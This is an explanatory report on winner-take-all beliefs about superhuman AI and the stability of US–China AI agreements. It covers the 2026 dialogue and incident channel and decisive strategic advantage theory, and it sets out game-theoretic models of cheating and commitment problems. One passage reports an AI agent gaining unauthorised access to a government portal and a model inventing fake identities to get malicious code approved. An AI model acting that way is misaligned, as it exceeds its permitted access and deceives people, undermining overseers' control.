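# Winner-take-all beliefs about AI and the stability of US–China agreements

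## The belief and what the two governments have agreed so far

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI), and since 2023 their governments have talked, on and off, about managing its dangers together. Some researchers and company heads want the two countries to go further and agree to slow or cap the most advanced work. Such a deal is hard to keep if either government believes that the first country to reach superhuman AI wins for good. Under most treaties, a country that cheats gains something, but the other can then retaliate, catch up or renegotiate. If the first to reach superhuman AI wins for good, a government that kept its word while the other cheated and got there first could do none of these things.

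The winner-take-all belief is that the first state to reach superhuman AI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep it. "Decisive strategic advantage" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term (2014) for a lead large enough to dominate every rival. The belief can do damage even if it is false, because governments act on what they think is true. By early December 2026, Washington and Beijing had agreed to hold a dialogue about AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents, and their leaders had reached a loosely worded understanding about military use. They had not agreed to any limits on building AI, so no agreement has yet tested the belief.

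### Terms, and who builds the systems

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as capable humans. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. Neither definition gives inspectors a clear test, so two governments that signed a treaty banning AGI could sincerely disagree about whether a particular system is AGI. Frontier AI, meaning the most capable models at a given time, is easier to identify, but a frontier model is an ordinary one a year or two later. Most proposals for limits start with compute, the computing capacity (mainly advanced chips) that developers use to train and run AI, because chips are physical objects made in a small number of factories and kept in large buildings that use a lot of power.

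The main developers of frontier AI in the United States are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's SpaceX. In China they include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI. A promise between the two presidents works only if each government can make its own companies keep it. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX all called for tighter regulation of frontier development in September 2026, after the researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic over the risk of superintelligence. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, argued that such regulation would need American and Chinese cooperation, and also warned that the United States should actively prevent China from becoming the dominant AI power. Trump and the Chinese leadership both at first criticised the idea of deliberately restricting AI.

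Chinese firms release many of their strongest models as open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. No government can recall a model once copies are in circulation, so any future agreement could limit only models that developers have not yet released.

### Four kinds of arrangement

The arrangements two rival AI powers might make differ mostly in how much each side must give up and how much it must know about the other.

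Dialogue is the least demanding form of cooperation, because neither country loses any capability by exchanging views. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) traces the official talks to November 2023, when both governments recognised the need for them. Their representatives met in Geneva six months later, with modest results.

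An incident channel adds an expectation that each side will warn the other when something goes badly wrong, but it still leaves both free to build whatever they like. Even this limited commitment could be undermined by the winner-take-all belief. A serious incident is also evidence of what a system can do, and a government that thinks it is in a race for permanent dominance may prefer to keep that evidence to itself.

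Under verified limits, each government caps something, such as the size of training runs or a particular line of research, and lets the other check that it has done so. This is a much bigger step than dialogue because each side gives up something it could have used to get ahead. A government that holds the winner-take-all belief can keep up a dialogue in good faith, but it will find it far harder to keep to a cap in good faith.

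A shared-holder arrangement is the most demanding. The United States and China would both keep frontier AI and accept limits on it, with no date after which either would be allowed to pull ahead, so each would have to live indefinitely with a rival of similar power. Anyone who thinks the contest must end with one winner will see this arrangement as a pause before one side defects.

Analysts disagree about how far up this scale the two governments should try to go. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, Brookings, 2026) argues for staying near the bottom, with a modest exchange of technical best practice, without negotiation, on shared problems such as cyber threats, weapons-related misuse and reliability failures. It would keep export controls, open-source policy and access to American models off the table. It also recommends delegations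 that pair senior officials with technical experts, because the 2024 Geneva meeting stalled. The excluded topics are more or less the ones that decide who leads. The dialogue is therefore robust, because a government loses nothing in the race by attending, but it also cannot slow the race. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (Center for American Progress, 2026) is more ambitious, urging the two governments to begin exploring how to pace frontier development itself, starting with a shared way to define urgent safety concerns.

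So far only a dialogue and an incident channel exist, and the channel exists mainly as a commitment to create one.

### The September 2026 summit

Trump and Xi discussed AI regulation at a summit in May 2026 and agreed to launch the current talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). In early September, the plan was for US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent to lead a mid-month session, which Chen (2026), in *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, described as the first official meeting of Trump's second term devoted exclusively to AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, instead reported AI as part of a broader meeting. Its *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers economic and trade consultations between Bessent and Chinese vice-premier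 He Lifeng in New York on 20 September, and gives the AI part one sentence at the end. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that count as national security threats, according to Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the outcomes in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China published its own as a list of eight items, which Xinhua carried as *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). The AI passages in the two documents are a few lines long and nearly parallel.

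| | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | for "SI incidents" | for "AI incidents" |

Both accounts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments seem to count the New York conversation as the opening one.

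The most visible difference is the American text's use of "super intelligence" in the name of the dialogue. In White House usage the term means AI, including systems already on sale. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed replacing it, as ChinaTechNews.com explains, and he had already used the new name at the United Nations that month. The name therefore doesn't show whether American officials expect superintelligence in the technical sense of machines far beyond human ability, or whether the talks are about such machines.

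Beijing may not have accepted the name. The White House said that both sides had agreed to use it, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). The Chinese list does not use it anywhere, and the headline of *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet Caixin, uses the ordinary Chinese word for artificial intelligence instead.

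The incident channel has a larger gap, since neither government has defined an incident. Berkowitz found it unclear what events would justify using the channel and what each side would then tell the other. Two cases from the preceding months show why the definition matters. In June an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal, and in August the public learned that an Anthropic model had invented fake identities and contacted real people to get malicious code approved. Both were serious failures of control, but if the channel were only for national security threats to the United States or China, probably neither would have triggered a call.

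Each government also indicated how far it was willing to go. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, supported the dialogue but wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. In Beijing on 28 September, a foreign reporter said the new mechanism looked like the narrow American approach, limited to safety and alerts, and asked the Foreign Ministry whether China was changing its own broader position. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI and was also willing to keep talking to Washington through the intergovernmental dialogue, according to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026). Washington therefore opposes anything resembling a global regime, while Beijing thinks rules belong in one, which leaves bilateral talks as the option both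 accept.

CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) described the summit as producing no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating. The Chinese list ends with a related agreement by the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention as soon as possible. This may also help prevent escalation.

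### What followed in November

Bessent set out the American view on 10 November in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two countries would keep competing over AI but had to work together to reduce risks and avoid misunderstandings, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to share practices for testing advanced models before release, and he stressed keeping human judgment in command of the technology. Either side would be able to warn the other directly of serious incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) states explicitly that none of this included a commitment to slow development.

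The exchange on testing is the most substantial of these plans. Governments that compare how they test models learn something about what the other side considers dangerous, and any later system of verified limits would need an agreed way to measure a model. But the exchange was only an expectation stated in a speech. A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement had explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

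Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. In September Trump had been reluctant to add guardrails because he feared losing the American lead. Now he told NBC that both leaders thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but added that "we didn't get into the definition", as quoted in BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day he said that he would not allow strong regulation meant to control and suppress the technology. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI security risks and for AI to remain always under human control. The article also reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship as a whole, with no specific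 provision for AI. It mentions "super intelligence" once, in the summary of Trump's remarks.

The day after the meeting, Bessent made the most concrete claim about it, telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story. Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should begin without a human involved. The first version would cover an air-defence battery that picks its own targets, but the second might not. Xinhua's account of the meeting includes only Xi's general call for human control and no military commitment. More than a week later, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reported that neither side had explained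 how the understanding would work.

Even on its broad reading, the understanding restricts how the two countries use AI and leaves them free to build it. A government convinced that whoever builds superhuman AI first wins permanently could accept the understanding without slowing down. Bessent said it had nothing to do with competition, and he argued in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Three days before the leaders met, the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad.

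The November exchange promised in September may not have taken place as a separate event. Xinhua recorded no session of the dialogue in Shenzhen, and Bessent described none afterwards. He had said beforehand that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the two governments may count the leaders' conversation as the exchange. If so, it produced the phrase about minimum guardrails and the military understanding, but no published text that both sides share. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where AsiaOne expects tariff cuts and the trade truce to be the unfinished business.

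## What a decisive strategic advantage is, and the five claims behind the belief

In his book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom says a country or project has a decisive strategic advantage when its technological and other advantages are "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination", as quoted by Mateusz, who studied the question at the research group Convergence Analysis. This is a very high bar. Russia and the United States can each destroy the other with nuclear weapons, but neither can dominate the other. According to the EA Forum's short reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, domination may also require safety from attacks that nobody can mount yet. The entry also describes the advantage as relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

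The definition covers what the holder could do, and Bostrom treats whether the holder would do it as a separate question, as Katja Grace (2014) explains in her chapter summary, *Superintelligence 7*. A holder that used its advantage could set up a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. As Bostrom (2005) describes it in *What is a Singleton?*, that agency can block any threat to its own supremacy and could be a democratic world republic or a dictatorship.

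"World domination" is hard to test for, so Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, proposes a narrower criterion. The holder must be able, acting alone, to stop everyone else from developing technology stronger than its own while it continues developing, and it must plausibly have the political will to do so. A weapon that kills nearly everyone might therefore give a terrorist group a decisive advantage but not a democracy, because no democracy would use it. Bostrom's separation of ability from will is more useful for agreements between rivals. Technical evidence can help show whether a rival could dominate, but its choice to do so would depend on intentions, which inspectors cannot measure.

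### Leads that fall short, and one that goes further

An ordinary technological lead gives a country better aircraft or chips, and its rivals copy the technology or make up the difference elsewhere. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) described the dominant view in American politics at the time as a wish to preserve this kind of general lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. The paper adds that if AI spreads through economies gradually, as Industrial Revolution technologies did, other states can probably keep rough military parity by developing and adopting it themselves.

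A commercial first-mover advantage is smaller still. The first company to market wins customers and revenue, but usually by selling its product, which spreads the capability. The AI researcher Paul Christiano, in a contribution to Grace's post, argues that small groups with a new technology normally sell or lease it because it is worth more at larger scale. Grace notes that AI systems could together produce more than humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage, if different owners controlled the copies.

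Military superiority can also fall short of a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) uses "subnuclear dominance" for a position in which a state can subdue its adversaries by non-nuclear means while nuclear deterrence still works. It uses "strategic monopoly" for a position that overturns the nuclear balance and leaves rivals subject to the holder's will. Only a strategic monopoly matches Bostrom's definition.

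Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, distinguishes a decisive strategic advantage from an "overwhelming strategic advantage" in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. A state with a decisive advantage has a negligible chance of failing to get what it wants from any adversary, but it may suffer heavy losses in the process. With an overwhelming advantage, it also gets its way with negligible losses. A United States that could defeat China but might lose a few cities to surviving warheads would have a decisive advantage but not an overwhelming one. It might also judge that a confrontation wasn't worth the lost trade or the resources taken away from its own rapid growth.

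Delaney's distinction helps with an objection from Mateusz, who notes that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq but still failed to impose the governments it wanted. He also cites North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants have kept industrial societies out with Stone Age technology. These cases show that ruling people without unacceptable losses takes much more than superior force. They are weaker evidence against a decisive advantage in Bostrom's sense, since the stronger side held back partly because it had too little to gain to justify a greater effort. Mateusz concedes that this is true of North Sentinel.

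### Two hard cases

Delaney argues that the gap in capability is what matters, and rejects the idea of a threshold that gives supremacy to whoever crosses it a week earlier. A lead of a given length produces a larger gap when the field is moving faster. Suppose the United States reaches every AI milestone six months before China. If some measure of capability doubles every year, the United States will always have about 1.4 times China's capability, but if it doubles every month, the ratio will be 64.

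At the slower pace, a six-month lead is an ordinary one. At the faster pace, it might be decisive for a while, if a 64-fold edge were enough to neutralise weapons the rival already had. But monthly doubling cannot last, and a six-month lead gives much less advantage once progress slows, so the leader would have to act before then. If it acted successfully, it would halt the rival's programme and the lead would begin to widen. A lead that stays at six months has therefore not been turned into domination, and it cannot support the belief that the winner keeps its position.

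The technology analyst Dan Wang reaches a similar conclusion from the Chinese side, in a letter quoted in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*. He expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely behind any American superintelligence. Unless the advantage is decisive immediately, he sees no reason to assume that Washington could keep a monopoly, since it could not keep one over the atomic bomb.

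In the other case, one country's economy grows to ten times the size of its rival's without the use of force. This is not a decisive advantage by itself. At market exchange rates the American economy is already more than ten times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot dictate to Russia, mainly because Russia has nuclear weapons. Growth on this scale also takes long enough for the smaller country to see it happening and respond. If two economies start at the same size, one growing at 30 per cent a year needs about eleven years to become ten times as large as one growing at 5 per cent.

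A country with an economy ten times the size of its rival's could still gain a decisive advantage by spending the surplus on missile defences that made the rival's arsenal useless, or by using its economic power to cut the rival off from advanced technology. Pimpale's criterion handles this well because it depends on whether the richer country can stop the poorer one from developing stronger technology, and doesn't require a war. He thinks an enforceable treaty that set up one international AI project, with harsh penalties for defectors, would give the project's collective leadership a decisive advantage.

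The economic route also makes winning less dependent on building AGI first. Katzke and Futerman note that a state might gain from AGI by spreading it through its economy, even if that state did not lead in developing it. The second country to build AGI could then outgrow the first.

### The five claims

The winner-take-all belief combines several claims, each of which could be false while the others were true:

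1. Superhuman AI is near enough to plan for.
2. The first country to reach it pulls away, and nobody catches up.
3. The leader can turn its lead into power that defeats a rival's defences, including its nuclear arsenal.
4. The leader can keep that position for good.
5. The leader would use it against the rival.

The belief needs the first four claims. Strictly speaking, someone could think that the first superhuman AI will settle everything and not expect it until 2100, but they would have no reason to refuse a ten-year cap today. The belief guides present policy only if superhuman AI is near. If followers can catch up, a country whose rival cheated can recover. If the nuclear arsenal survives, the weaker side keeps its second-strike capability (the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack) and can still refuse demands that threaten its existence. And if the leader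 cannot keep its position, the loser gets another chance to compete.

The claim that one country could pull away usually rests on an intelligence explosion, meaning rapid, self-reinforcing progress that begins when AI does the work of improving AI. To defeat a rival's nuclear arsenal, a decisive advantage has to remove at least one of the three things that Pimpale says deterrence relies on: leaders able and willing to order retaliation, weapons that survive a first strike, and damage that matters to the attacker. Bostrom thinks the leader's position could last because it could use its superiority to prevent others from catching up, while surveillance and other security technologies suppressed challenges from within. He said only that a singleton "might be perpetually stable".

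The whole belief is less likely to be true than any one of the claims behind it. If a government gave each of the first four an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, it should put the whole belief at about 41 per cent. Faster progress would make several of the claims more likely at once, though. Katzke and Futerman argue that superintelligence gives its first developer a decisive military advantage only if the leap in capability is extremely rapid or discontinuous, because otherwise rivals keep pace or intervene. A government that thinks losing would be permanent may also act on the belief at odds well below 50 per cent.

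A government could want a decisive strategic advantage for itself if it believed only the first four claims, but to fear losing, it must also expect the winner to use its position, which is the fifth claim, or at least be unwilling to assume that it won't. American officials who believed the first four could in principle live with a Chinese lead if they thought Beijing would leave them alone, and the same is true of Chinese officials and an American lead.

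The one partial precedent is the US monopoly on atomic weapons from 1945 to 1949. Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, which retells Bostrom's account, describes serious discussion of exploiting it. The philosopher Bertrand Russell at times supported preventive nuclear war, as did the mathematician John von Neumann. The United States instead proposed international control of atomic weapons through the Baruch Plan of 1946, which Stalin rejected because the Soviet Union could easily be outvoted. Bostrom attributes the restraint to fear of losing what one already has, the danger of splits within one's own side, and the moral and political consequences of mass killing. This is only modestly reassuring, because a method of disarming a rival without bloodshed would avoid many of those consequences, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine an advance promise that would bind the holder of a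 decisive strategic advantage, whom nobody could punish.

### The proponents' case for racing

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest case in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his *Situational Awareness*. He starts by arguing that superintelligence would amount to billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much smarter than the best human. He expects them to make a century of military progress in less than a decade.

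His evidence that such a lead would be decisive is the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and had dug in. The American-led coalition, whose technological lead he puts at 20 to 30 years, won the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could produce an equally lopsided result, and that a lead of months might be enough in a rapid intelligence explosion.

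He extends the argument to nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage them, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for each incoming missile. An economy growing by tens of per cent a year would pay for it all. He also argues that the advantage could be permanent, because a dictator with robotic police and soldiers programmed to obey would no longer have to fear a coup or a popular revolt.

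Aschenbrenner also argues for racing on safety grounds. He thinks the United States would rush through the most dangerous stage of development with a two-month lead, but could spend part of a lead of about two years making the systems reliable.

Hendrycks and colleagues write that a nation with sole possession of superintelligence "might be as overwhelming as the Conquistadors were ...". They propose that states deter one another from seeking such a monopoly by threatening sabotage, and do not conclude that Washington should race for one. The Aztec comparison is imperfect. When readers of Grace's post debated the Spanish conquests in 2014, some objected that European diseases and many local allies accounted for much of the Spanish success.

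Unlike China, the Aztecs and Iraq could not strike their attacker's homeland with nuclear weapons. The two analogies therefore support the claim that a technological lead wins wars, but the claim about nuclear arsenals depends on forecasts of technology that nobody has built. The Gulf War also failed to produce lasting control, since Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another twelve years.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic reaches a similar fear through a thought experiment. He asks readers to suppose that a "country of geniuses" with perhaps 50 million inhabitants appeared somewhere in about 2027 (Axios, *Behind the Curtain*, 2026). In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that if one country's military owned it and no other country had anything equivalent, the contest would resemble "a war between humans and mice". Swarms of autonomous drones could defeat any army, and an AI strategist could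 outplay any government. His worst case is a global totalitarian dictatorship, and he ranks the Chinese Communist Party first among those he worries about. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he thinks AI of this kind is likely if current trends continue for another year or two.

Amodei's own remedy can look just as threatening to Beijing. In an earlier essay, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he called for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and wrote of an "eternal 1991". Katzke and Futerman cite both phrases as language that gives China and Russia clear reason to fear for their security.

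Amodei's company has since argued for something weaker than winner-take-all. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urges Washington to lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by tightening chip controls and stopping Chinese firms from copying American models. It argues that labs with more compute find better algorithms, and that AI that helps build its successors speeds this up, so the advantage grows into a durable lead. But Anthropic also rejects the idea of a race with a finish line. It expects a continuing contest for advantage, in which the side with weaker models might still win by adopting AI faster. Anthropic competes with the Chinese firms these measures would hold back, so it also has a commercial interest in the policy.

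The two positions lead to different views of agreements, though both expect the best terms when China has the least bargaining power. Aschenbrenner says hopes for a safety treaty are "fanciful" while the race is close, and would offer China a deal only once an American victory was clear. Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts now, though it thinks they will go best when the United States is far ahead.

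## How the belief gives each side a reason to break a deal

Aschenbrenner's main objection to a safety treaty in a close race is that "breakout" would be too easy. He argues that the reward for racing ahead with an intelligence explosion would be too great, as would each side's fear that the other was about to do it. The blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) quotes and disputes his argument. Whether he is right depends on how much each side thinks it would gain by winning and how likely its rival is to notice a breakout in time.

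### A worked example

Suppose the United States and China agree not to build superhuman AI. To illustrate the winner-take-all belief with invented numbers, suppose each country values lasting dominance over the other at 100, a working deal at 50, and subordination at 0.

A country that secretly breaks the deal gets a head start. If its rival doesn't notice, the cheating country has a 90% chance of winning a prize worth 100, so unnoticed cheating is worth 90 on average. If the rival notices in time, it abandons the deal too and the two race on equal terms. Each then has an even chance of winning, which is worth 50, but the expense and danger of the race reduce that by 10, to 40.

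Let *d* be the chance that the rival notices the cheating before the cheat's lead is out of reach. Cheating is then worth 90 × (1 − *d*) + 40 × *d*, or 90 − 50*d*. Keeping the deal is worth 50, so the deal holds only if *d* is above 80 per cent. The time the rival would have to notice depends on how fast AI could improve itself.

If both governments instead think the leader will do only somewhat better than the follower, first place might be worth 60 and second place 40. Unnoticed cheating is then worth 58 and an even race is still worth 40, so cheating is worth 58 − 18*d* on average. The deal holds if *d* exceeds about 44 per cent. Inspectors who caught half of all violations in time could protect this deal but would be far too unreliable to protect the first.

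The required detection rate also depends on the other assumptions. If the head start won only seven times in ten, the winner-take-all deal would need a detection rate of 67 per cent instead of 80. If an open race left each side 30 worse off instead of 10, the required rate would fall to 57 per cent, because a cheat would lose more if its rival noticed. But the threat to race must also be believable. A country that lets a cheat carry on can expect 10, so if racing left it more than 40 worse off, it would do better to give in.

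### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by breaking an agreement, whatever the other does, even though both do better if neither breaks it than if both do. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only by working together, but either can catch a rabbit alone. Each will hunt the stag if confident that the other will, and otherwise will settle for a rabbit.

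The worked example can be either game, or neither. The table gives the payoff to one country under three sets of assumptions.

| | Winner takes all, no detection | Winner takes all, 90% detection | 60 for first and 40 for second, 50% detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep the deal | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| This country cheats, the rival keeps the deal | 90 | 45 | 49 |
| Both cheat | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| This country keeps the deal, the rival cheats | 10 | 37 | 41 |
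| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Keeping the deal is always better |

With no detection, a country does better by cheating whether its rival is honest (90 against 50) or also cheats (40 against 10). With 90 per cent detection, it no longer gains by cheating on an honest rival, but it should still cheat if it expects its rival to. In the last column, a country does slightly better by complying even when it is certain its rival is cheating, because second place is tolerable and a race is expensive.

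Good inspection can therefore turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which each country should keep the deal only if it is confident enough that its rival will too. At 90 per cent detection, a country should keep the deal if it thinks there is at least a 38 per cent chance that its rival is keeping it. At 85 per cent detection, that chance must be at least 64 per cent, and just above the 80 per cent threshold the country must be nearly certain.

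*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, analyses a similar choice. In its model, two identical countries each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. Exactly one of them will build AGI first and get *A*, and the other will get *B*. A country that stays at the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x*, less than half, of being first. If either country accelerates, both lose *c*, which covers shared harms such as misuse, war or an AI that escapes control.

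In the model, a country gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) by accelerating against a cautious rival. The game is a prisoner's dilemma whenever this gain is greater than the shared cost, *c*. When *c* is larger, it becomes a coordination game with the same structure as a stag hunt. Under the winner-take-all numbers, with *x* at one in ten, the gain is 0.4 × 100 = 40, so only a shared cost above 40 could make restraint stable. With 60 for first place and 40 for second, the gain is 0.4 × 20 = 8, so a cost above 8 is enough.

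Countries therefore face a prisoner's dilemma if they believe that winning is worth far more than losing and that racing does little harm to the racer. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* separates the hope of winning from the fear of losing. In the post's model, a country that builds alone is certain to win, so its temptation to break a deal with an honest rival depends on the value of winning and the risk of disaster, not on how bad losing would be. Fear of losing matters when a country thinks its rival is already cheating. A government motivated only by fear of losing could therefore be a reliable partner if it were confident that the other side was complying.

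### Why threats of later punishment fail

Many agreements between states survive without anyone to enforce them because the parties expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose an ordinary trade treaty is worth 50 units a year to each side. A country that cheats gets 90 for one year, then its partner retaliates and each gets 40 a year. Cheating gains the country 40 once and loses it 10 every year after that, so a country that expects to trade for more than four further years does better by keeping the treaty.

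This is a simple case of the folk theorem in game theory, by which players who care enough about the future can sustain cooperation by threatening to punish anyone who cheats. This works only if the players don't know which round is the last. If they do, both will cheat in that round because nobody can punish them afterward. The threat to stop cooperating in the last round then can't deter cheating in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

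Under the winner-take-all belief, any round might be the last, because the victim of successful cheating could never retaliate. The threat of retaliation works only against cheating that fails or that the rival notices in time, and the worked example already includes both cases.

In a second version of their model, Abraham and colleagues let the countries choose their pace again in every round until AGI arrives. AGI has a fixed chance of arriving in each round, and until it does, the countries earn smaller returns from ordinary AI progress. Each country keeps to the baseline pace unless the other accelerates, after which both accelerate permanently. The threat of permanent acceleration can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any given round and steady progress brings higher returns than racing in the meantime.

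Whether a deal is stable can depend on how soon AGI is expected. Suppose the gain from accelerating is still 40 and the shared cost is zero. Suppose also that a year of mutual restraint is worth 1 more than a year of mutual racing, and a year of racing alone is worth 2 more. The formula then allows a stable deal only while the chance of AGI arriving in any year is below about 13 per cent. The same treaty could therefore be stable when AGI seems twenty years away and unstable when it seems three years away.

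In practice the chance would probably rise over time, a case that Abraham and colleagues leave to future work. Both governments could then foresee a date after which the deal would no longer hold. This would weaken the threat before that date too, for the same reason that a known last round does in a repeated game.

Root (2026), also at RAND, reaches a gloomier result in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*. The paper starts with a single-round game in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has an incentive to sabotage the other. The rivalry gets worse when Root adds repeated rounds, "wonder weapons" or the option of striking first. He finds room for cooperation only after adding shared risks that build up over time.

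### One believer is enough

A deal fails if either side breaks it, so its stability depends on the side with the stronger incentive to cheat. Suppose Washington holds the winner-take-all belief, Beijing expects a 60–40 split, and each has a 60 per cent chance of noticing a violation in time. Cheating is worth about 47 to Beijing, so Beijing keeps the deal. It is worth 60 to Washington, so Washington breaks it. The deal would also fail if their beliefs were reversed. Any detection rate between 44 and 80 per cent would protect a deal between two sceptics but not one between a sceptic and a believer.

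A government that is unsure of the belief may still break a deal if it suspects that its rival is convinced. If it gives the belief an even chance of being true, it values winning at 80 on average and losing at 20. With a 75 per cent chance of detection, cheating on an honest rival is worth 48.5 to it, slightly less than the 50 from keeping the deal. But a convinced believer values cheating at 52.5, so it will cheat. Against such a rival, the undecided government expects 36.5 if it keeps its word and 40 if it races. It should break the deal first if it thinks there is more than a 30 per cent chance that the rival is a believer.

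The rival may have a reason to break the deal even if it does not hold the belief. It may suspect that the first government does, or that the first government suspects the rival of holding the belief. Private assurances do little to help, because a government that planned to cheat would give them too. Only a government that had firmly rejected the belief could ignore these suspicions, since it would not much mind coming second.

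China may be in a position like this. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see no clear public sign that Beijing is trying to reach superintelligence first, but they warn that it may feel compelled to try if the American story of a race takes hold. If they are right, American speeches about winning could weaken a future agreement even if meant mainly for American voters.

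### Deals that fail without any cheating

Inspectors can look for violations, but a deal can also fail because power shifts while both sides obey it. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. Both sides want a bargain, but one cannot trust the other to keep it once the other is stronger.

War destroys things, so there should usually be a settlement that both sides prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that one reason rational states fight anyway is that no authority above them can hold them to their promises. A rising state would rather make concessions than be attacked while it is weak, but it cannot bind itself to keep making them once it is strong. Its rival can see this coming and may attack first. In his account, the state's growth alone would not cause such a war if it could commit to future concessions.

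*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) turned this into a general condition. Two sides are dividing a stream of benefits, and each could use force to lock in a share, though doing so would destroy some of the total. The surplus is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by force. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts from one period to the next by more than the surplus, because the side about to gain power would have to promise the other more than it will later have any reason to give.

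The worked example fits this condition if "force" means leaving the deal and racing openly. Each side could get 40 that way, which leaves a surplus of 20 out of 100. Suppose Beijing expects the American chance of winning a later race to rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Washington could then secure 80 by racing, so the most it could credibly promise Beijing is 20. Beijing can get 40 by racing today, so it should leave the deal now. The same reasoning holds whenever Beijing expects the American chance to rise above 70 per cent.

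A cap on the size of training runs might leave chip production and research on better methods unrestricted, and an advantage in either could decide who would win if the cap collapsed. Even perfect inspection would not solve this problem, because neither side would be cheating. Beijing therefore has a reason to care about American chip controls while it negotiates about safety. Washington would have the same problem if it expected China to overtake it in chipmaking while a cap was in force.

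The speed of the shift matters as much as its size. Powell describes a later model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over land that itself makes its owner stronger. Fearon found that the two never fight as long as small concessions cause small changes in power, even though each concession invites another. But if control of a single place, such as a mountain pass, makes the odds of victory jump, bargaining can collapse. Two governments that expected AI to shift power gradually could keep adjusting their terms. Under the winner-take-all belief, however, superhuman AI is like the mountain pass, and neither government would willingly concede the decisive step.

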